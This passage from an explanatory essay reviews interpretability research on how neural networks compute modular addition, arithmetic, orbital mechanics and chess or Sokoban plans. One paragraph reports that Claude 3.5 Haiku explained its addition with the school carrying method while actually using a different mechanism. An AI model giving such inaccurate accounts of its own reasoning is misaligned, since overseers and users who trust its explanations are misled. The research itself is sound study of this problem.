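$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and there is a similar formula for the sine. The network's last step gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

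with one term for each frequency. The answer with the highest score wins.

For 50 + 100 and $c = 37$, $a+b-c$ is 113, so the angle is $k$ complete turns and the cosine is 1, its highest possible value, at every frequency. For any other answer, the angle is not a whole number of turns, so the cosine and the score are lower.

With only one frequency, though, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, the answer 29 is one place short of a whole number of turns and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer is almost half a turn off and scores −0.99, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network in the main experiment used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer, 37, scores 5, and the best wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6.

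### Evidence that the network adds this way

In Quine's terms, a formula can fit a network's answers without guiding them. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested the effect of changing the network's inner states. Of the 512 units in its hidden layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced those units' activity with the formula's values, the error rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

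They also edited the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. The rule alone therefore did better at the task than the whole network. They also blocked the ten signals, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that the last step uses to compute its answer. The network then did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

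Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. The researchers also changed the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data. Among the networks they trained with weight decay, every one that generalised used some version of the method.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a rule in a network is only a by-product of fitting the data. The network fills the gaps in its table of 12,769 problems with a compact procedure that people can state and use to predict its answers. A defender of direct fit could correctly reply that the network only fills gaps and never leaves the table. With 113 labels, it cannot even receive the number 200. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change during training as a move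 from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That seems fair if the principle is the structure of this one table, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the network has learned addition in general.

### How the rule replaced the memorised answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the network ended up using, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did when they kept only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on training problems when they removed them.

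During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers and did not use the final frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually switched from memorised answers to the waves on the training problems, although its error on unseen problems barely changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and accuracy on the unseen problems rose sharply.

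For thousands of passes, the network held both a growing rule and a set of memorised answers. Someone who tested it only on new problems would have concluded that it had learned nothing general. Accuracy jumped suddenly because the network lost the memorised answers, after the rule had already formed.

### Different procedures for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many used a different method from Nanda's. They call Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

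A 12-hour clock face shows how the Pizza works. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9, so all three midpoints are on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6, because 8 + 10 = 18, which wraps around to 6 on the clock. Every pair with the same answer has its midpoint on the same line, so a network can average the two positions and check which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in.

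The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, though the three sums are different. The networks compensated for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle was closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it answered 32.8% of problems correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, while a Clock network with three circles answered them all correctly.

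This weakness also helped the researchers tell the methods apart. With $w$ now standing for $2\pi k/59$, the two scores for an answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. In a network left with one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

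The network's design largely determined which method appeared. The Clock has to multiply signals from the two numbers, and attention makes that possible. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU units produce easily. When Zhong and colleagues weakened the attention, networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Some networks seemed to use both.

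Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others used lines or curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how those networks computed their answers for later work. Their test for a circle was strict, so some networks that failed it may still have relied on waves. Even so, these networks could answer every unseen problem correctly, although no one knew how most of them did it.

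McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists. Each wave in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though without sharp boundaries, and the sets overlap most strongly at the correct answer.

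McCracken and colleagues also prove that a few waves are enough. Suppose there are $n$ numbers and a network uses $m$ frequencies drawn at random. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For an even chance ($\rho = 0.5$) and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough for 113 numbers and twelve for a million. A complete table of sums would grow from 12,769 rows to a trillion.

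The Clock and the Pizza count as one rule or two depending on how closely the description has to match the network. They are two by the strict standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed, because their intermediate steps differ. Neither is how schools teach addition, and *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the Pizza "unfamiliar, but interpretable". A researcher who had looked only for carrying and columns would have missed both methods.

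### Sums in language models

A general language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums appear in its training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four such models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) short problems such as 226 − 68, covering all four basic operations, with no extra training on arithmetic. Their most detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights.

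To find which parts of the model mattered, researchers ran it on one problem while replacing a single part's activity with that part's activity on a different problem. They counted the part as important if the replacement changed the answer a lot. The resulting circuit of important parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance, on a measure based on the score given to the correct answer. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation.

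Most of these units followed patterns that people can recognise. One was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when one number in the problem was even or fell within a certain range. A computer program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such pattern. For 226 − 68, many units each push the model slightly towards 158, but no single unit works out the answer.

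Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching units off. When they removed all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it should help with fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. The drop was partial because each answer relies on several heuristics. Removing units from all the heuristics relevant to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant ones.

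The heuristics also help explain the model's mistakes. Slightly more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, contrary to what the researchers had suspected, but they gave less total support to the correct answer. Some units failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern, and others supported the right number only weakly.

These results fall between direct fit and the view that generalisation needs a rule. Each heuristic is a small rule that covers many problems, and the model does not look up stored sums. But the heuristics together do not form a procedure that works for every problem. Hasson and colleagues would expect a learner to fit its data with many local adjustments like these, though they would not expect so many to be readable.

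Llama3-8B differs from the small networks trained on modular addition partly in degree. In both, many signals each favour a set of answers, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. In the small networks, a handful of waves treat all the numbers in the same way, so a person can write one formula that covers every problem. In Llama3-8B, the sets are uneven and have gaps, and a person would need a long list of heuristics and their strengths to predict which sums it will get wrong.

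Nikankin and colleagues point out limits to their study. They chose the types of heuristic themselves, so they could only find patterns that people would think of. Llama3-8B also reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, which hides the digits that the school method works with. *Clustering and Alignment*, however, describes research in which small transformers trained on longer sums split the work into separate streams for different digits. The four models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much more capable models released since.

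In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. This is closer to a general method than to a loose collection of heuristics, because the two paths compute different parts of the answer and each covers many sums. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was post hoc in Lipton's sense, and it misdescribed the mechanism. People looking for a network's rule therefore can't rely on the network's own explanation.

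### Orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Newton's law also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law.

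They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

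Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it briefly on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network that already used Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples. They gave it 1% of the forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they had a computer search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance.

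For comparison, the researchers gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities. This learner only averaged the forces in the two most similar cases it had seen, which is almost the simplest form of direct fit. The formula search recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples. A system can therefore produce answers that obey Newton's law without containing the law, as long as it starts with the right variables. The transformer may have lacked a good way of representing the situation, more than a formula.

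The comparison put the transformer at some disadvantage. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network could not infer that mass from the orbits, whereas the other learner was given it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their masses. The formula search still gave a wrong law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, so the objection weakens the result but does not overturn it.

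The five formulas don't fully support their interpretation that the network uses different makeshift laws for different samples. All five came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search for a short formula can give unstable results when the predictions don't follow one. The test also measured how the network adapts to a new task, not how it predicts orbits.

Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, even though they had been trained on a great deal of text about physics. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa sees such tests as a way to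 decide how far to trust a model's predictions in areas where nobody yet knows the truth.

### A network that learned Kepler's rule

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the published network had learned this layout only roughly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points, from which it would be hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

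The researchers trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up as the networks predicted one step after another, and sometimes a predicted planet fell into the sun. To make the networks more robust to these errors, the researchers added noise to the training data. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. To see what a network had learned, they used probes, simple models trained to read a chosen quantity from its internal states.

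| Past positions available | How well probes read the force ($R^2$) | How well probes read the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect reading. Networks given 100 positions apparently computed the ellipse and continued along it, which is Kepler's approach, while those given only two represented the force, which is Newton's. The networks with more positions made better long-range predictions, so using the more fundamental law did not work better for this task.

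A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. If $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $M$ is the sun's mass, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{r_t^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions can't predict well without something close to the last term, so the task nearly forces it to represent gravity. A network given 100 positions can predict well in another way.

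Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up than Vafa's, with one planet and a sun whose mass never changed. Their probes also show only that the networks contain the information, not that they use it. A related blog post, *kepler newton*, argues that a transformer without Newton's forces can still have a valid world model, Kepler's. That is reasonable for Liu's networks, where the ellipses turned up, but they did not turn up in Vafa's original network.

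An ellipse is a compact rule that people can read, so a network that hasn't learned Newton's law may still have learned a rule. An ellipse also differs from direct fit, because a few numbers determine the whole curve, as they do for a parabola. But Kepler's rule applies to fewer cases than Newton's law. If a second heavy star came close to a planet, the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse, while Newton's law would still give the force from each star. How far a network can generalise therefore depends on which rule it has learned, as well as whether it has learned one.

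### What makes a rule more likely

In modular addition, networks learned the rule sooner when they had more training data, although Hasson and colleagues expected dense sampling to make rules unnecessary. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 10 or 20% of the problems, the networks never generalised within 40,000 passes through the data. With 30 to 50% they generalised after a delay, and with 60% or more they did so straight away. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising becomes more complex with each extra example, while the rule's complexity stays the same. Dense data may favour direct fit for faces, but where a short rule exists and similarity is misleading, it makes the rule the simpler solution.

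The number of examples seems to matter as well as the share of cases they cover. Training on 20% of the problems was too little for addition modulo 113 (about 2,550 examples) but enough for addition modulo 401 (about 32,000). With the usual weight decay, a penalty on large weights, networks trained on about 840 examples of addition modulo 53 never generalised. They did when the penalty was five times as strong, presumably because memorising so few examples incurred little penalty at the usual strength.

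None of Nanda's modular-addition networks generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, worked in some runs, but a penalty that pushes individual weights to zero never worked. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty failed because the wave method needs computation to be spread across many units. A penalty that makes one kind of network easier to interpret might therefore prevent another kind from learning its rule.

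*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory that explains these effects as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, in which weight decay favours whichever performs the task with smaller weights. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples. A network can therefore lose a rule it has learned. The survey also reports that researchers could produce or prevent the delay by changing the size of the initial weights, which also mattered in the odd-ones experiment.

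Longer training can partly make up for a lack of weight decay. Sheppard and colleagues' division networks still generalised without it, but took about 13 times as long. But more training does not always turn heuristics into a rule. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. Its heuristics became steadily more like the final set, and there was no sign that a different method preceded them or was replacing them.

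The evidence on size is less direct. Weight decay softly limits how large a table a network can hold. A language model has billions of weights, and sums are only a small part of what it learns to predict, so it may gain little from replacing adequate heuristics with an exact rule. However, no experiment described here varied only a language model's size. Limited capacity also can't be the only reason for compact solutions, since Shai and colleagues' larger transformers learned them too. In Liu and colleagues' networks, the limit that mattered was on how much of the past they could access.

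Each of these conditions changes which solution is most efficient or easiest to reach, but researchers cannot yet predict from the task and training settings which procedure a network will learn. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks mathematicians which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

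## Whether acting with foresight requires an internal plan

Whether a chess move is good depends on what both players do afterwards, so a network that plays well must somehow take later moves into account. It could work out those moves while choosing its own, or training could have taught it to react quickly to the current position in a way that reflects their consequences.

### Plans and trained reactions

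Suppose someone has painted a number on every square of a maze, showing how many steps it is from the exit. A robot that always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest number will take the shortest route, although it never represents any step beyond the next one. The painter could have calculated the numbers by giving the exit 0 and applying

$$d(s) = 1 + \min_{s'} d(s')$$

to every other square $s$, where $s'$ ranges over its neighbours. All the foresight went into the numbers before the robot arrived. If someone then blocks a corridor on the route, the robot will step back from the obstacle, head for the low number in front of it again, and go back and forth until somebody repaints the maze.

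A plan is a set of inner states that stand for future steps and influence the present choice. The painted numbers influence the robot, but they don't stand for particular steps. Being able to predict future steps from a model's inner states doesn't show that it plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning. They therefore require interventions, which change an inner state and check whether the later behaviour changes with it.

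Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a planning agent must also evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The theorems about world models don't establish that an agent does any of this, because a large enough table of reactions could satisfy them.

### Whether training favours search

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training might produce networks that search for good actions. Training tends towards simple solutions, and when a task needs very complicated behaviour, a short procedure for finding good actions could replace a long list of reactions, much as the chain of exclusive-ors replaces a table.

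In his 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov objects that this argument measures simplicity by program length and ignores running time. By "search", Vendrov means evaluating several candidates and returning the best one. Programmers like search because it takes little code and leaves the work to the computer, but a network can do only a fixed amount of computation in each pass through its layers. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so checking every sequence of four moves would mean evaluating about $30^4$, or 810,000, positions. Vendrov expects gradient descent to use the computation for something more useful, perhaps a "diffuse bundle of heuristics".

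The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes. With no shortcut available, search is efficient compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could then lead training to produce it. Vendrov also thinks that evolution was under more pressure than gradient descent to produce search, because a genome has to be compact, while a modern network has more weights than it needs.

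John Wentworth, the researcher behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, gave two replies. The first is that good heuristics are often general. For example, a traveller can estimate any journey by first ignoring traffic and timetables. A network that stored such heuristics once could search efficiently, without listing thousands of candidates. The second is that search is recursive, in that solving one problem creates smaller ones. Getting to the airport requires getting to the station, which may require finding the car keys. These smaller problems vary so much that one procedure for solving problems might be more efficient than a separate reaction to each.

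Part of this dispute is about what counts as "search". Wentworth counts any general method of solving problems, even if it examines very few candidates. Vendrov replied that people solving hard problems may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, and called this "not very search-like". The rest of the dispute is about whether training produces one procedure that serves many goals. Wentworth's replies are more persuasive for systems that face many different problems than for a network that only has to win at chess.

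### Strong chess without explicit search

The chess engine Stockfish chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a network could play without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates.

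Their program has the network rate each legal move, then plays the one with the highest rating. This takes one pass through the network per legal move, or about 30 in a typical position, though people often describe it as chess from a single pass. In Vendrov's sense, the program therefore does a very shallow search outside the network, comparing candidate moves without playing through the opponent's replies.

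Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. In fast games on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that used search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation can't explain this result.

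Ruoss and colleagues call the play "grandmaster level", while *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" because the rating depends heavily on the opponents. One possible reason the rating varies is that people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. The network was bad at finishing won games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between winning strategies without completing any of them, because its predicted chances of winning no longer showed which move was closer to checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish, which uses search, choose the move when the top five all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so some of the moves behind the rating came from search.

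The experiment makes it hard to argue that strong chess requires explicit search when choosing a move. But much of the network's foresight came from Stockfish's searches, as the robot's came from the painter. "Amortized" in the paper's title refers to using computationally intensive searches during training so that the network can answer quickly later.

The results also don't show what happens inside the network. Transformers might carry out a few steps of look-ahead from layer to layer, in which case deeper ones should do better. Among smaller versions with the same total number of weights, one with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with 16 solved 81.3%. However, the four-layer version solved only 40.5%, and going from 16 layers to 32 brought no improvement. The benefit of depth is also weak evidence of look-ahead because depth helps with many kinds of computation.

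### Later moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a different network, from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally uses the network to guide a search, but they ran the network alone. It has 109 million weights, gives every legal move a probability in one pass, and rated above 2600 on Lichess without search. The network keeps a separate set of inner states for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at a given square.

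"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela Chess Zero on 22,500 puzzles that its network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A probe trained on the network's internal states predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

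To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced its states on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the third move would land reduced the probability of the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Among squares without an obvious role, even the most sensitive typically produced only the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 37%.

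They also found an attention head that copies information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that one link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability the network gives the correct move from 50% to 18%. The network therefore has internal states that represent a later step and influence the present choice, so they are a plan by the definition above.

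Jenner and colleagues found a modest kind of plan. They deliberately picked positions that were hard to judge at a glance and followed only the best line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also used difficult puzzles, but examined moves further ahead and tested whether the network considers alternatives. Probes could read the fifth move and, much less reliably, the seventh. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other.

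The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn takes a sacrificed knight. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Researchers can therefore identify parts of the look-ahead, but nobody can yet describe it as a single procedure.

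These findings are evidence against the idea that a network can only react to the current board in a single pass. They are weaker evidence against Vendrov's argument, because following a few lines for several moves involves far less than evaluating thousands of candidates. Leela's network is also more likely than most to show foresight, because it was trained to predict which moves a search would prefer.

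### Right moves that the network does not play

A network can contain a good plan and not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the chess engine Leela's network would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the right move at an intermediate layer but did not choose it in its final output. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves by the winning side.

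The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the link that Jenner and colleagues had found made the right first move even less likely. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher for the right move than for the move the network preferred.

About 87% of the puzzles called for a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal states to counter one such preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The same change raised its success on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. The preference for safe moves probably helps in ordinary games but carries over to positions where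 it does harm.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. In a position where White could give checkmate immediately, the network gave the checkmating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mistake to signals that put too much weight on a defensive task involving another pawn. This was one position, but it supports Sandmann's point that look-ahead competes with other influences. Someone who correctly read the plan inside such a network would still sometimes predict the wrong move.

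### Routes in a box-pushing game

The clearest examples of internal plans come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained on the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how the boxes move. Its recurrent network updates its internal states three times before each action.

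The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow from both ends, and the agent sometimes abandoned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

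To test whether the routes affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to the same place. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed its inner states to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never use and to add an arrow towards the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent completed the level by the long route.

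| Route changed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same change with random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same change with random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely between probes, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The agent also began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the point in training when its routes became readable, as one would expect if it used them to plan.

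*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of the same design builds its routes. Its inner states form 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers describe future paths. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing the information these path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

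The procedure is simple enough to follow on paper:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Small tables of weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer to continue straight and turn only when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over.
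4. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The network learned this procedure in training, and people can use their knowledge of it to change what the agent can do. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its routes faded over longer distances. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. Their account is incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the channels, but they found the same main features in four other networks trained separately.

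Sokoban is close to the exception that Vendrov allowed for. Every level is a new maze, and one wrong push can make it unsolvable, so memorised reactions are of little use. The network's grid of inner states also helps, because it matches the board and updates repeatedly, which makes it well suited to extending paths. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in an agent with a different design, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

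### Rhymes chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses how a line will end before writing it, even though it produces text one word or part of a word at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Inner signals for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and also changed the words leading up to it.

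Hanna and Ameisen treat forward planning and backward planning as separate abilities. In forward planning, an inner state that represents a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same state also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. They tested both on a very short task with models from the Qwen-3 family. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model planning to write "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a".

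The model with 14 billion weights wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while those with fewer than 2 billion always wrote "a". The models that succeeded had internal signals for the coming word, and switching these off made "an" less likely. In the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, which often failed, amplifying the signals fivefold greatly improved their choices. Smaller models sometimes had information about the later word but didn't use it to choose the earlier ones, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

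Longer plans were much rarer. Given the first lines of 985 couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time. They often chose a rhyme early but seldom adjusted the rest of the line to lead up to it. A model can evidently write passable couplets by choosing a rhyme early and fitting it in at the end of the line.

*What's the plan?* (2026) seems to disagree. It reports that adding a signal for a particular rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words before it in 23 openly available models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes a related test, which swaps in the inner state from a poem with a different rhyme and checks whether the new line follows that rhyme. Interventions like these show that a model can use a plan it is given, but they are less informative about how often it forms one on its own. Hanna and Ameisen also found more planning in ordinary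 prose once they pushed the models towards a chosen word, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

### Plans written out as text

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence during one pass through its layers, but the text it has already written is part of the input for each new word. That text therefore works as a memory and can allow much longer calculations.

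In the odd-ones task, a model could write down "even so far" or "odd so far" after every bit. It would then need only the last entry and the next bit to write the next entry. Each step could be a trained reaction, but the reactions and the written record together would carry out the full rule on strings of any length. Anyone could follow the procedure by reading the text, though the weights alone would contain only a small part of it.

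This is one way to understand recent progress in mathematics, a field that Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein thought in 2020 was out of reach for direct-fit models. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*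 (2026).

Hasson and colleagues underestimated either direct fit or what AI systems could add to it, and we can't tell which from the proof. The system that produced it included written steps, a checker that could reject mistakes and, for part of the work, a mathematician. Hasson and colleagues' argument was about what a network does when it maps an input to an output. Each of Claude's steps might still have come from something like direct fit, with the written text keeping the argument coherent and the checker catching errors. Or the steps might have depended on plans inside the network, like the rhyme in the couplet but extending much further ahead.

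A finished proof can't settle whether foresight requires an internal plan, because it records why a theorem is true, not how anyone found it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed by computer a 76,000-line version of the proof that appeared five days after the first version and was less than a two-hundredth as long. The proof checker, Lean, accepts a valid proof whether its author followed a careful plan or stumbled on it. The steps a model writes while working are better evidence, since they can affect what it does next, but they may omit or misdescribe the underlying computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described the addition method taught in school after using a different one.

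*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had reached a very high standard two years earlier without writing anything. Written plans are valuable when a problem takes many steps that can each be checked, but they seem to matter less when a network has learned from billions of examples to judge a position quickly.

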